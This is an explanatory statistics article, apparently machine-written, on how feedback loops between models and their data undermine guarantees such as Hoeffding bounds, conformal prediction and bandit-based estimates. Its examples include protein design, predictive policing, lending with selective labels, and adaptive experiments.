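# Feedback loops between learned models and their data, and which statistical guarantees survive them

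## What do standard statistical guarantees assume about the data?

A feedback loop occurs when a model fitted to past data influences the data later used to test or retrain it. A bank that lends only to applicants with good model scores finds out only whether those applicants repay. A chemist who lets a model pick the next compound to synthesise ends up with measurements of compounds that scored well. Such loops are common, but the usual guarantees about a model's accuracy, such as an error rate with a stated margin, are proved by assuming that the model does not influence the data. How much a loop weakens a guarantee depends on which step of the proof it breaks, and the steps differ between guarantees.

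Each data point has an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and a label, such as whether the borrower repaid or what the photograph shows. A model is a function that predicts the label from the input. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In classification it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and for numerical labels it may be the distance between the prediction and the true value. Practitioners want to know the model's risk, which is its expected loss on a new point from a stated distribution. They can't compute the risk directly because they don't know the distribution, so they split their data, fit the model on a training set, and measure its average loss on a test set (or holdout set) not used for fitting. The standard assumption is that the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn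 separately from the same distribution.

### An error rate with a margin

The simplest guarantee for a test set comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent test losses, each between 0 and 1, and any margin ε,

P(|average test loss − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 test points this is √(3.69/2000), or about 0.043. If a classifier errs on 10% of those points, the interval for its true error rate is 5.7% to 14.3%. An interval computed this way misses the true rate for at most one test set in twenty. The inequality holds for any model and any distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many test points. The same textbook notes that thousands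 of papers a year present improvements of 0.01 or less as important. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400 test points.

The proof uses independence in two places. First, the test losses must be independent of one another, because the proof bounds the expected value of an exponential of their sum and needs independence to split that expectation into n separate factors. If the test set were instead one photograph copied 1,000 times, the average loss would be either 0 or 1, whatever the risk.

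The model must also be independent of the test set. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes a classifier and then considers its errors on the test points. Those errors are i.i.d. because the classifier does not depend on the test points. Training errors lack this independence, and a model that memorises every training label has zero training loss whatever its risk. Reusing one test set causes a milder form of the same problem, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the model with the smallest test error will tend to look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 models all guess at random on a yes-or-no question. Each has a true error rate of 50%, yet on 1,000 test points the best of them will show an error rate of roughly 45%, outside the margin just computed. Choosing that model makes the choice depend on the test data. A feedback loop also breaks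 independence, because the model influences the data.

### The usual interval for a mean

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the worst possible distribution. Most published intervals rely instead on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent draws is approximately normal around the true mean, with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw. Replacing σ with its estimate s gives the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96·s/√n. For the classifier with 10% errors, s is about 0.3 and the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%, less than half the width of Hoeffding's. However, the 95% coverage is approximate and becomes exact only as n grows to infinity.

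Independence justifies the √n here. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus a covariance term for every pair of points, and 1,000 points form 499,500 pairs. Under independence, all of those terms are zero. If every pair instead has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is 3.3 times what the formula implies, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 45% of the time (assuming the average is still roughly normal). The estimate s hardly changes, so the computed interval doesn't reveal the problem.

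### Conformal prediction and the rank argument

Both of these guarantees concern an average. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the 1990s, gives an interval for each individual prediction and requires a weaker assumption. The simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) fits the model on one part of the data and records the size of its prediction errors on a separate part, the calibration set. It then uses one of the larger errors as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

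Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts boiling points and wants intervals with 90% coverage, meaning that an interval should contain the true value with probability at least 90%. The chemist records the model's errors on 19 calibration compounds, sorts the errors, and takes the 18th smallest, say 6 degrees. For a new compound with a predicted boiling point of 140 degrees, the interval is 134 to 146 degrees.

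Including the new compound's error, there are 20 errors in all. If nothing distinguishes the new compound from the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true boiling point exactly when the new error is no bigger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which means it is among the 18 smallest of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

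Given n calibration errors sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted failure rate α, the rule takes the error at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1−α and, if there are no ties, at most 1−α+1/(n+1). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) includes this upper limit in its statement of the guarantee. With 19 errors, 95% coverage requires using the largest one. For 99% coverage, at least 99 errors are needed, because with fewer the position exceeds n and the interval becomes infinite. The guarantee does not depend on the model's quality, but a poor model has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

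The argument assumes that the new error could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence. This property is called exchangeability, and data have it if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose a classifier labels photographs from one camera whose lens is, on any given day, clean or dirty with equal probability. The classifier errs on 5% of photographs through a clean lens and on 35% through a dirty one, so its risk over a random day is 20%. Photographs from a single day are exchangeable, so an error followed by a correct answer has the same probability, 13.75%, as a correct answer followed by an error. But the photographs are not independent, because one error makes a dirty lens more likely and raises the chance of a second error from 20% to about 31%.

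A thousand test photographs from that one day will show an error rate near 5% or near 35%, and almost never within 4.3 points of 20%, so the holdout bound fails here. Conformal prediction keeps its coverage if the calibration photographs and the new one come from the same day. If the calibration photographs come from Monday and the new one from Tuesday, the new photograph is no longer equally likely to take each of the 20 places, and the guarantee no longer holds.

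No other construction can remove conformal prediction's dependence on exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a conformal set consists of exactly the candidate labels for which a permutation test, which compares the data with their own reorderings, would not reject exchangeability. The paper also gives a short proof of the known result that any method that guarantees coverage for every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction.

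### What 90% coverage leaves open

The 90% is an average over everything random, including the draw of the calibration set and the kind of input that comes next. This is called marginal coverage. It allows 95% coverage for a group that makes up four fifths of the population and 70% for the remaining fifth. Conditional coverage is stronger, because it requires the interval to contain the truth 90% of the time for each kind of input. When there are only a few kinds, this is easy to achieve by sorting the calibration errors within each group and giving each group its own threshold, although each threshold is then based on fewer errors.

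With continuous inputs, conditional coverage becomes impossible in any useful sense. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a method guaranteeing it for every distribution would do no better at a given input than a rule that ignores the data and returns every possible label with probability 90% and none otherwise. For a numerical label, that means an interval of infinite expected length. This is because the training data almost surely contain no point with exactly that input, so labels could behave quite differently there without the data showing it.

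Coverage also varies with the calibration set. In the boiling-point example, with i.i.d. data and no ties, the true coverage for a given set of 19 calibration errors follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. It averages 90%, but about one calibration set in twenty gives less than 77%. More calibration data narrow this spread, but only under the i.i.d. assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the distribution of the calibration errors need not approach the population's, however many errors there are. For example, a distortion shared by every measurement does not average out as more measurements are added.

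### When the test inputs follow a different distribution

Statisticians have long had a remedy for covariate shift, which is one departure from identical distributions. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and test, but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled test photographs, 800 taken outdoors and 200 indoors, but users will send equal numbers of each. The classifier errs on 5% of outdoor photographs and 20% of indoor ones, which makes 40 errors of each kind and an error rate of 8% on the test set. The error rate on users' photographs will be 12.5%.

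The developer can recover the right figure with importance weights. The importance weight of a data point is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Outdoor photographs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and indoor ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.

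The correction reduces precision. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 640, so the 1,000 weighted photographs provide about as much precision as 640 photographs taken from the users' own mix. Weights also can't make up for missing data. If the developer had collected no indoor photographs, the indoor weight would require division by zero, and reweighting the outdoor photographs would not reveal the indoor error rate.

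The same weights can restore the coverage of conformal prediction under covariate shift. The n+1 points no longer have equal chances of being the test point. Each point's chance is proportional to its weight, and the threshold is adjusted to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tests this on 1,503 noise measurements of NASA aerofoils, using 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of the test points without shift, but only 82.2% when the test inputs were resampled to favour certain values. Weights computed from the known resampling rule raised average coverage to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample size was smaller. In practice, the weights have to be estimated, typically from a large set of unlabelled inputs.

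All of this assumes that the test distribution is fixed in advance. The users' half-and-half mix does not depend on which 1,000 photographs the developer collected, and the weights 0.625 and 2.5 would be the same for any other thousand. The proof also assumes that the test point is independent of the training data. When a model selects the next inputs, both conditions fail, because the new input distribution and the weights depend on the training data. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift.

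### How a model reaches its future data

A model affects later data most directly by selecting inputs, as when a chemist synthesises whichever compound the model ranks first. This selection can also be unintended. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the example of speech recognition products that work worse for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so later recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model fits non-native speakers even less well.

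A model can also determine which labels are observed. Employers learn how well someone works only if they hire that person, lenders see repayment only on loans they grant, and police forces record crime mainly where they patrol. In each case the input exists whatever the decision, but the pair of input and label enters the data only after a particular decision. Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of loop would not exist if the pair entered the data regardless of the decision.

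A third way a model can change its data is by changing people's behaviour. When a lender charges a higher interest rate to a borrower with a high predicted risk, default becomes more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the general case, in which a model deployed on a digital platform influences what people do and so changes the distribution that generates the data. Weighting the inputs does not correct for this change if the relation between input and label has also changed.

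Finally, a model may produce the data directly. Text and images from generative models end up on the internet, where developers collect material for the next training set. *Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, studies such a system, in which records of interactions with one model become training data for later ones and model outputs begin to replace human annotations.

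## What goes wrong when a model chooses its own next inputs?

Suppose a laboratory wants a brighter fluorescent protein. It measures the brightness of a few hundred variants, fits a model to the measurements, and then makes new variants that the model predicts will be bright. This is feedback covariate shift, which Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define in three steps:

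1. The training points are i.i.d. Each input comes from a distribution P(X), and each label comes from P(Y | X), the distribution of the label given that input.
2. The training data determine a new input distribution, which may differ for every training set.
3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its label comes from the same P(Y | X) as before.

In the protein experiments, the new distribution has an explicit formula. The probability of making each of the 8,192 possible variants is proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). With λ = 0, all variants are equally likely. With λ = 6, a variant is about 20 times as likely as one whose predicted brightness is 0.5 lower. A different training set would give different predictions and therefore different probabilities.

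The definition allows any rule for turning data into a new input distribution, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter. Only the distribution of the label given the input has to stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable for proteins, since a variant's brightness doesn't depend on why the laboratory made it. It fails when predictions change the labels themselves, as with the lender's interest rates.

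Most laboratories repeat the cycle. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) generalises the definition above to multiple steps, starting with n i.i.d. points. Each later input comes from a distribution that may depend on all the points before it, while the distribution of the label given the input again stays fixed. This covers active learning, in which an algorithm requests labels for the inputs most likely to improve the model, and black-box optimisation, which searches for the input with the best label. After the first step, even the training data are no longer i.i.d., because they include points that an earlier model selected.

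### Unfamiliar inputs and lucky errors

Feedback covariate shift can make predictions worse in two ways, which people often confuse. First, the new inputs may be unlike the old ones. If the laboratory trains the model on variants with one or two mutations and then makes variants with ten, the model may predict badly. This problem does not require feedback, because it would also happen if the laboratory had chosen ten mutations before taking any measurements.

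The other problem is that the noise behind the model's errors also influences which input comes next. Suppose K candidates all have the same true value, and the model's prediction for each is that value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Each prediction is correct on average, but the laboratory picks the candidate with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest error. On average, the prediction for the chosen candidate is too high by about 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.51 for K = 100.

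Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. For any candidate named in advance, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 gives an interval that contains the true value with 90% probability. For the chosen candidate, the interval contains the true value only if the largest error is below 1.645. With K candidates, the probability of that is 0.95 to the power K, which is 60% for ten candidates and 0.6% for a hundred.

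The model is equally accurate for every candidate, so the overestimate doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs. If the laboratory chose candidates at random, or with a second model whose errors were independent of the first's, the first model's expected overestimate would be zero.

Equal true values are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the true values are normal with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. The expected overestimate is then σ²/√(σ² + τ²) times the figure for equal true values and standard normal errors. With 100 candidates and σ = τ = 1, it is 1.77 instead of 2.51, and the chosen candidate's expected true value is also 1.77 above average. Choosing the highest prediction is therefore still a good way to find good candidates, even though the prediction is too high. Shared errors do less harm because they don't affect which candidate ranks first. With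 equal true values, a correlation of 0.75 between errors halves the overestimate.

A laboratory that knows σ and τ can remove this bias by shrinking every prediction towards the average, multiplying its distance from the average by τ²/(σ² + τ²). In practice it has to estimate both numbers, and the formula assumes normal distributions.

### What fresh data restore

Once the laboratory finishes training, the model and the new input distribution are fixed. If the laboratory then draws new variants from that distribution and measures them, the measurements are i.i.d. given the training data. Hoeffding's inequality and the other standard guarantees apply again, for this model and this distribution.

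The same reasoning applies to a single chosen candidate. Suppose each candidate's prediction is a single noisy measurement, and the laboratory picks the best of 100. A second measurement of the winner will be correct on average, so it will typically be about 2.51 lower than the first. The laboratory should leave the first measurement out of its final estimate, because the average of the two would still be about 1.25 too high.

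Setting aside some of the original data before training helps only partly. Fannjiang and colleagues explain that those points are independent of the model but still come from the old input distribution. The remaining mismatch is ordinary covariate shift, which weighted conformal prediction can handle.

Fresh data give a valid estimate of the error rate for only one round. If the laboratory adds them to the training set, the model changes, and so does the input distribution. Ten rounds with 1,000 new measurements each require 10,000 in total. For all ten error-rate intervals to hold simultaneously with probability 95%, the margin must also grow from 0.043 to 0.055.

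### A loop that feeds itself

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues published a simple model of how such forecasts can go wrong. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, which represent two districts with equal crime. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the district it represents. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

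Suppose the first discovery is in the red district. Two of the three balls are now red, so the next discovery will also be in the red district with probability 2/3. Any particular sequence of n discoveries, k of them in the red district, has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences, so every possible number of red discoveries, from 0 to n, has the same probability, 1/(n+1).

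In the long run, the red district's share of patrols settles at a random value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that one of the districts ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols, and a 20% chance that one ends up with more than nine tenths. If crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols.

The discoveries are exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many are red, not their order. This makes the problem hard to notice. If the red share settles at 80%, the list of discoveries looks like i.i.d. data from a city where 80% of crime is in the red district. An analyst with only this list would compute confidence intervals that narrow around 80% as the list grows, although the true figure is 50%.

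The missing information is the number of patrols. In multistep feedback covariate shift terms, the district is the input and whether a patrol finds crime is the label. The chance of finding crime in a given district never changes, so dividing discoveries by patrols would show equal rates.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed uses the same idea. After a discovery, the police add a ball only with probability equal to the other district's current share of the urn. If 80% of the balls are red, a discovery in the red district adds a ball with probability 20%, and one in the blue district with probability 80%. If the districts have equal crime rates, the two colours are then equally likely to gain a ball, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, and the red share moves towards 50%. If crime rates differ, it moves towards the red district's true share of crime. But at an 80:20 split with equal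 crime rates, the correction discards 68% of discoveries.

### How closely does real policing resemble the urn?

Developers of predictive policing software have objected that the urn model uses the wrong data and ignores deterrence. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe both objections in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol, a large American vendor, has said it doesn't use arrests or drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, another product, have said they rely on victims' reports, which can come from a district whether or not police patrol it.

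Victims' reports would break the feedback loop between patrols and crime data if they were the only input and victims everywhere reported the same fraction of crimes. Combining reports with crimes that patrols discover only weakens the loop. Suppose one district has two thirds of the crime, victims report every crime, and a crime that a patrol also discovers counts twice. That district's share of patrols then settles at about 73%, rather than the 67% that would match its share of crime.

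One objection to the urn model is that patrols are supposed to prevent crime, whereas in the model they only discover it. If patrols do prevent crime, reports from the patrolled district fall and the next forecast leads to fewer patrols there, the opposite of what happens in the model. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction.

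A randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions provides some direct evidence about arrests. Officers received daily maps marking 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm using reported crime drew the map on some days and a police analyst on others, in random order. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two in the ethnic mix of people arrested. Arrests inside the marked areas were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

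This is reassuring about the algorithm's immediate effect compared with an analyst's, but it provides little evidence about feedback. The two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions, so any gradual distortion of the crime records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a loop through reported crime is possible. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several researchers behind an earlier study of the Los Angeles trial, which found that the software modestly reduced crime, had a financial stake in PredPol.

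Victims' reports can also mislead a model when there is no feedback. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on its districts, where the share of victims who report crimes to the police ranges from 13% to 33%. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it mark 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, the district with the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, the model marked a fifth of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims report, it marked 26% more than the true number. An area in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as an area in Kennedy for the model to mark it as a hot spot. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots per district roughly right, but their locations were often still wrong.

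Reporting may also depend on policing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, a 2025 paper on crime mapping, cites evidence that people are more willing to report crimes when they see the police as just and legitimate. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reports from a district and make it look safer than it is.

In the most detailed recent test of the loop, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. They compared a version of PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were concentrated. Patrols became more unevenly distributed relative to crime in all eight settings under PredPol's algorithm, in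 six with maps of the past month's crime, and in three with maps that used a longer history. The loop therefore doesn't depend on sophisticated software. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate of the three methods in seven of the eight settings and distributed patrols most evenly on average in six.

The direction of the bias varied as well. When the algorithm used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they mostly shifted towards White ones. In some settings the racial gap narrowed because patrols moved away from the group of neighbourhoods that had started with more of them. Semsar and colleagues make large simplifications, though, by treating police records as a complete list of crimes, applying one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, and leaving out deterrence.

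### Outcomes that nobody observes

The police in the urn model could patrol either district, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because a decision determines which of them enter the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on decisions in public institutions, gives the example of bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing if released, but a defendant held in jail has no opportunity to miss one. Medical tests and financial audits raise the same problem.

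Selective labels make pessimistic mistakes last longer than optimistic ones. If a lender's model is too optimistic about a group of applicants, the lender grants them loans, sees the defaults, and can correct the model. If the model is too pessimistic, the lender rejects them and never finds out whether they would have repaid. Similarly, when an algorithm stops sampling an option after a few unlucky results, its average for that option stays too low.

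Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those default. The default rate among approved borrowers is 5%. If the lender had approved everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 400 had defaulted, to 43%, if all of them had. The range would be just as wide with ten times as many applications if the lender still rejected 40% of them.

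Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the rejected applicants. If the lender chose by lottery, the rejected applicants would default at about 5% too. If loan officers relied on something missing from the records, such as an applicant's manner in an interview, the default rate of rejected applicants could be quite different. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of default differ by at most a factor of Γ between those whose outcomes were observed and those whose outcomes were not. In the example, Γ = 2 puts the default rate of rejected applicants between 2.6% and 9.5%, and the overall rate between 4.0% and 6.8%. The right value of Γ can't be determined from the data, so it has to come from other evidence.

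Selective labels can also change which model looks best. Mansouri studied 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. He compared three models by their average loss on the worst 5% of cases. The model that did best on granted loans came last when he estimated losses for all applicants. That estimate relies on extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 received a loan.

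For a firmer check, Mansouri ran a second experiment that hid about 55% of the known repayment outcomes. Assuming that hidden and observed outcomes followed the same pattern (Γ = 1) gave a ranking for all 120 pairs of models, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. The hiding rule corresponded to Γ = 3. Using that value for the 60 comparisons based on the worst 5% of cases gave 37 correct rankings and no wrong ones, and left 23 undecided.

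When the missing outcomes exist somewhere, choosing carefully which ones to recover can reduce uncertainty much more than choosing at random. In the same data, revealing the most informative 16% of hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty from hidden labels, compared with 16% for a random selection. A hospital could recover missing outcomes by tracing patients who went elsewhere for treatment, but a lender can't do the same for loans it never made, because they have no repayment record.

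Differences between loan officers can fill part of this gap. If applications are assigned to officers at random, some people whom a strict officer would reject will get loans from a lenient one, and the lender can see whether they repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, first released in 2023, develops methods based on this idea. These methods still provide no direct evidence about applicants whom every officer would reject. To learn about them, the lender could approve a random 5% of the applications it would otherwise turn down. Each of these borrowers would represent 20 such applicants, and the lender would have to absorb the losses from the extra defaults.

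## How can an effect be estimated from data that an algorithm chose to collect?

A website comparing two headlines can show each one to half its visitors for a month, or it can keep checking the results and show more visitors whichever headline is getting more clicks. An algorithm that shifts trials towards the option that looks better is called a bandit algorithm. It is designed to keep regret low, where regret is the expected reward lost by not using the best option every time.

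In medicine, regret can include avoidable deaths. A trial that doctors at the University of Michigan published in 1985 compared a heart-lung machine for newborns with conventional treatment, and assigned babies by a rule that favoured whichever treatment had done better so far. The first baby went on the machine and survived, the second had conventional treatment and died, and the next ten all went on the machine and survived. The rule kept babies away from what looked like the worse treatment, but it left only one observation of that treatment.

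Data are adaptively collected when earlier results influence what researchers measure next. This makes it harder to estimate how well each option works, even when every option gets thousands of trials.

### A bias in three trials

Suppose options A and B both succeed half the time. An algorithm tries each of them once and gives a third trial to the leader, tossing a coin if they are level. The natural estimate of A's success rate is its sample mean, which is its number of successes divided by its number of trials. The first two trials have four equally likely outcomes:

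| First two results | Chance that A gets the third trial | Expected trials of A | Expected successes of A | Expected sample mean of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 7/8 |
| Only A succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| Only B succeeds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both fail | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1/8 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 7/16 |

In the first row, for example, A's sample mean stays at 1 if B gets the third trial. If A gets it, the sample mean becomes 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, for an average of 3/4. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the expected value is 7/8.

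Overall, the expected sample mean is 7/16 for both A and B, which is 1/16 too low. This happens because an option with a lucky start gets more trials, which tend to bring its average back down, while one with an unlucky start often gets no more trials, so its average stays low.

Each individual result is unbiased. Suppose we subtract 1/2 from each of A's results and keep a running total of the differences. The algorithm decides whether A gets the third trial before anyone sees the result, so that trial adds zero to the total on average, whatever happened earlier. This running total is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. In the table, too, A's expected successes (0.75) are half its expected trials (1.5). The bias in A's success rate comes from dividing by the number of trials, which is random and depends on the results. The combined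 success rate of A and B over all three trials has a fixed denominator of three and is unbiased.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) proves an identity that gives the exact bias for any bandit algorithm. The bias of an option's sample mean equals minus the covariance between that mean and the option's number of trials, divided by the expected number of trials. In the example, that is −(3/32)/(3/2) = −1/16.

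This downward bias applies to an option that the experimenter named in advance, whereas picking a winner biases the estimate upward. If the experimenter reports only the higher of the two final sample means, the expected value of that mean is 11/16, which is 3/16 too high.

More data does not always make the problem negligible. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) consider two identical options with normally distributed outcomes and a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter splits the first half of the trials equally, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever option is ahead. With T trials, an option's sample mean is too low by about 0.27/√T on average. Its standard error is about 1.2/√T if it led at the halfway point and 1.8/√T if it trailed, so the bias is about 22% or 15% of a standard error, respectively,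 however large T is. For an option that trailed, the usual one-sided 95% upper limit falls below the true mean about 9.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

### Why the estimates may not be normal

The usual confidence interval for a mean relies on the estimate being approximately normal, which may not hold when a bandit algorithm collects the data. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, show that normality depends on whether one option is clearly best. They study experiments that run in batches, as when an app updates its algorithm weekly using results from many users.

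One popular algorithm, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. Suppose the first batch splits users equally between two equally good options, A and B. The difference between their sample means (A minus B), divided by its standard error, is a z-score with a standard normal distribution. With a large batch, the probability that A is better, given the data, is approximately Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Because z is standard normal, Φ(z) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

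A's share of the second batch is therefore completely unpredictable, and a larger first batch does not help, because z stays random at every batch size when the options are equal. If A were truly better, z would grow with the batch size and A's share would approach 100%, or whatever maximum the experimenter had set.

The ordinary least squares estimate here is the difference between the two sample means over all the data. The weight it gives the first batch depends on how the second was split, which in turn depends on the first batch's result. A more extreme first result makes the split more lopsided and increases the first batch's weight, so the estimate's distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With two equal batches and no limits on the probabilities, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 5.5% of the time, even with infinitely large batches.

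That error is small, but repeated updates give chance results early on more opportunities to influence the data. In simulations with 25 batches, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary least squares confidence intervals under Thompson sampling contained the true value less often than they should, even when the options differed slightly. For any batch size, some non-zero difference makes the normal approximation poor. Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties are common, and experimenters most need a reliable test when options are nearly tied.

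Estimates become approximately normal again if the number of trials of each option becomes predictable. Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave a condition of this kind in 1982, which researchers now call stability. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) defines an algorithm as stable if each option's number of trials, divided by some non-random number, converges to 1. For a stable algorithm, the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

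An experimenter who has not yet started collecting data can choose a stable algorithm. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) inflates the variance of the algorithm's posterior distribution by a logarithmic factor, as if its estimates were less certain. This makes the algorithm stable with two options and normally distributed outcomes, and increases regret by only a logarithmic factor. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) achieves stability with any number of options by adding a bonus to each option's estimated mean.

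Stability is harder to achieve when an algorithm also uses information about each person. These algorithms, called contextual bandits, usually rely on a model of how outcomes depend on that information. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that if the model is wrong, common algorithms such as LinUCB, which assumes a linear relationship, may never converge to a fixed policy.

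### How much bias remains under a stable algorithm?

Stability guarantees valid intervals only as the number of trials goes to infinity, and the intervals can remain inaccurate for many trials. Wang and colleagues calculate the remaining bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1, a well-known bandit algorithm. For trial t, UCB1 picks the option with the highest score, which is the option's sample mean plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the option has been tried so far. An option with few trials gets a large bonus, so the algorithm returns to it even after bad results.

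UCB1 is stable even when options tie, because it updates after every trial and its exploration bonus soon corrects an uneven split. Zhang and colleagues found non-normal estimates under a batched version, but that version used a few large batches, so it couldn't correct an uneven split until the next batch.

For each of k options tied for best, the expected z-score after T trials is approximately

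−(1 − 1/k) × σ/√(2 ln T),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. Without bias it would be zero. The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. With three tied options, σ = 0.99 and 1,000 trials, the expected z-score is about −0.18. A one-sided 5% test of whether an option's mean is below its true value then gives a false alarm 6.8% of the time, and the test in the other direction does so about 3.2% of the time. After 10,000 trials the first figure is still 6.6%. These error rates come from the leading term of the formula and assume normal outcomes.

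In a two-sided test, the two errors cancel to this order of accuracy. They therefore matter less to an experimenter who wants only a two-sided interval than to one who must decide whether a drug is harmful. Estimates for options that are clearly worse than the best also have little bias relative to their standard errors, and their main problem is that they rest on few trials. If one option is clearly best, the bias in its estimate is smaller still.

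The formula also implies that, within this family of algorithms, the expected z-score is inversely proportional to the square root of regret when at least one option is worse than the best. Halving the bias therefore requires four times the regret. The experimenter can instead subtract the predicted bias from the z-score, but this requires knowing σ and how many options are tied.

The result requires a stronger condition than ordinary stability. The number of trials must stay close enough to a prediction based on the options' sample means, and must rarely fall far below its typical value. Wang and colleagues prove that UCB1 and its close relatives satisfy this condition when the exploration bonus is large enough relative to the noise. Their theorems assume that the gaps between options stay fixed as the experiment grows, and Wang and colleagues offer only a conjecture for near-ties.

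### Weighting results by their propensities

The propensity of a choice is the probability that the algorithm would make it, given everything it had seen so far. Experimenters who record propensities can estimate A's mean without dividing by a random count. They divide each of A's results by its propensity, count every other trial as zero, and average over all T trials. This is inverse propensity weighting, which uses the same idea as the importance weights for covariate shift. If A's propensity in a trial is e, the trial contributes A's result divided by e with probability e, and zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore A's true mean, and since T is fixed, the average is unbiased.

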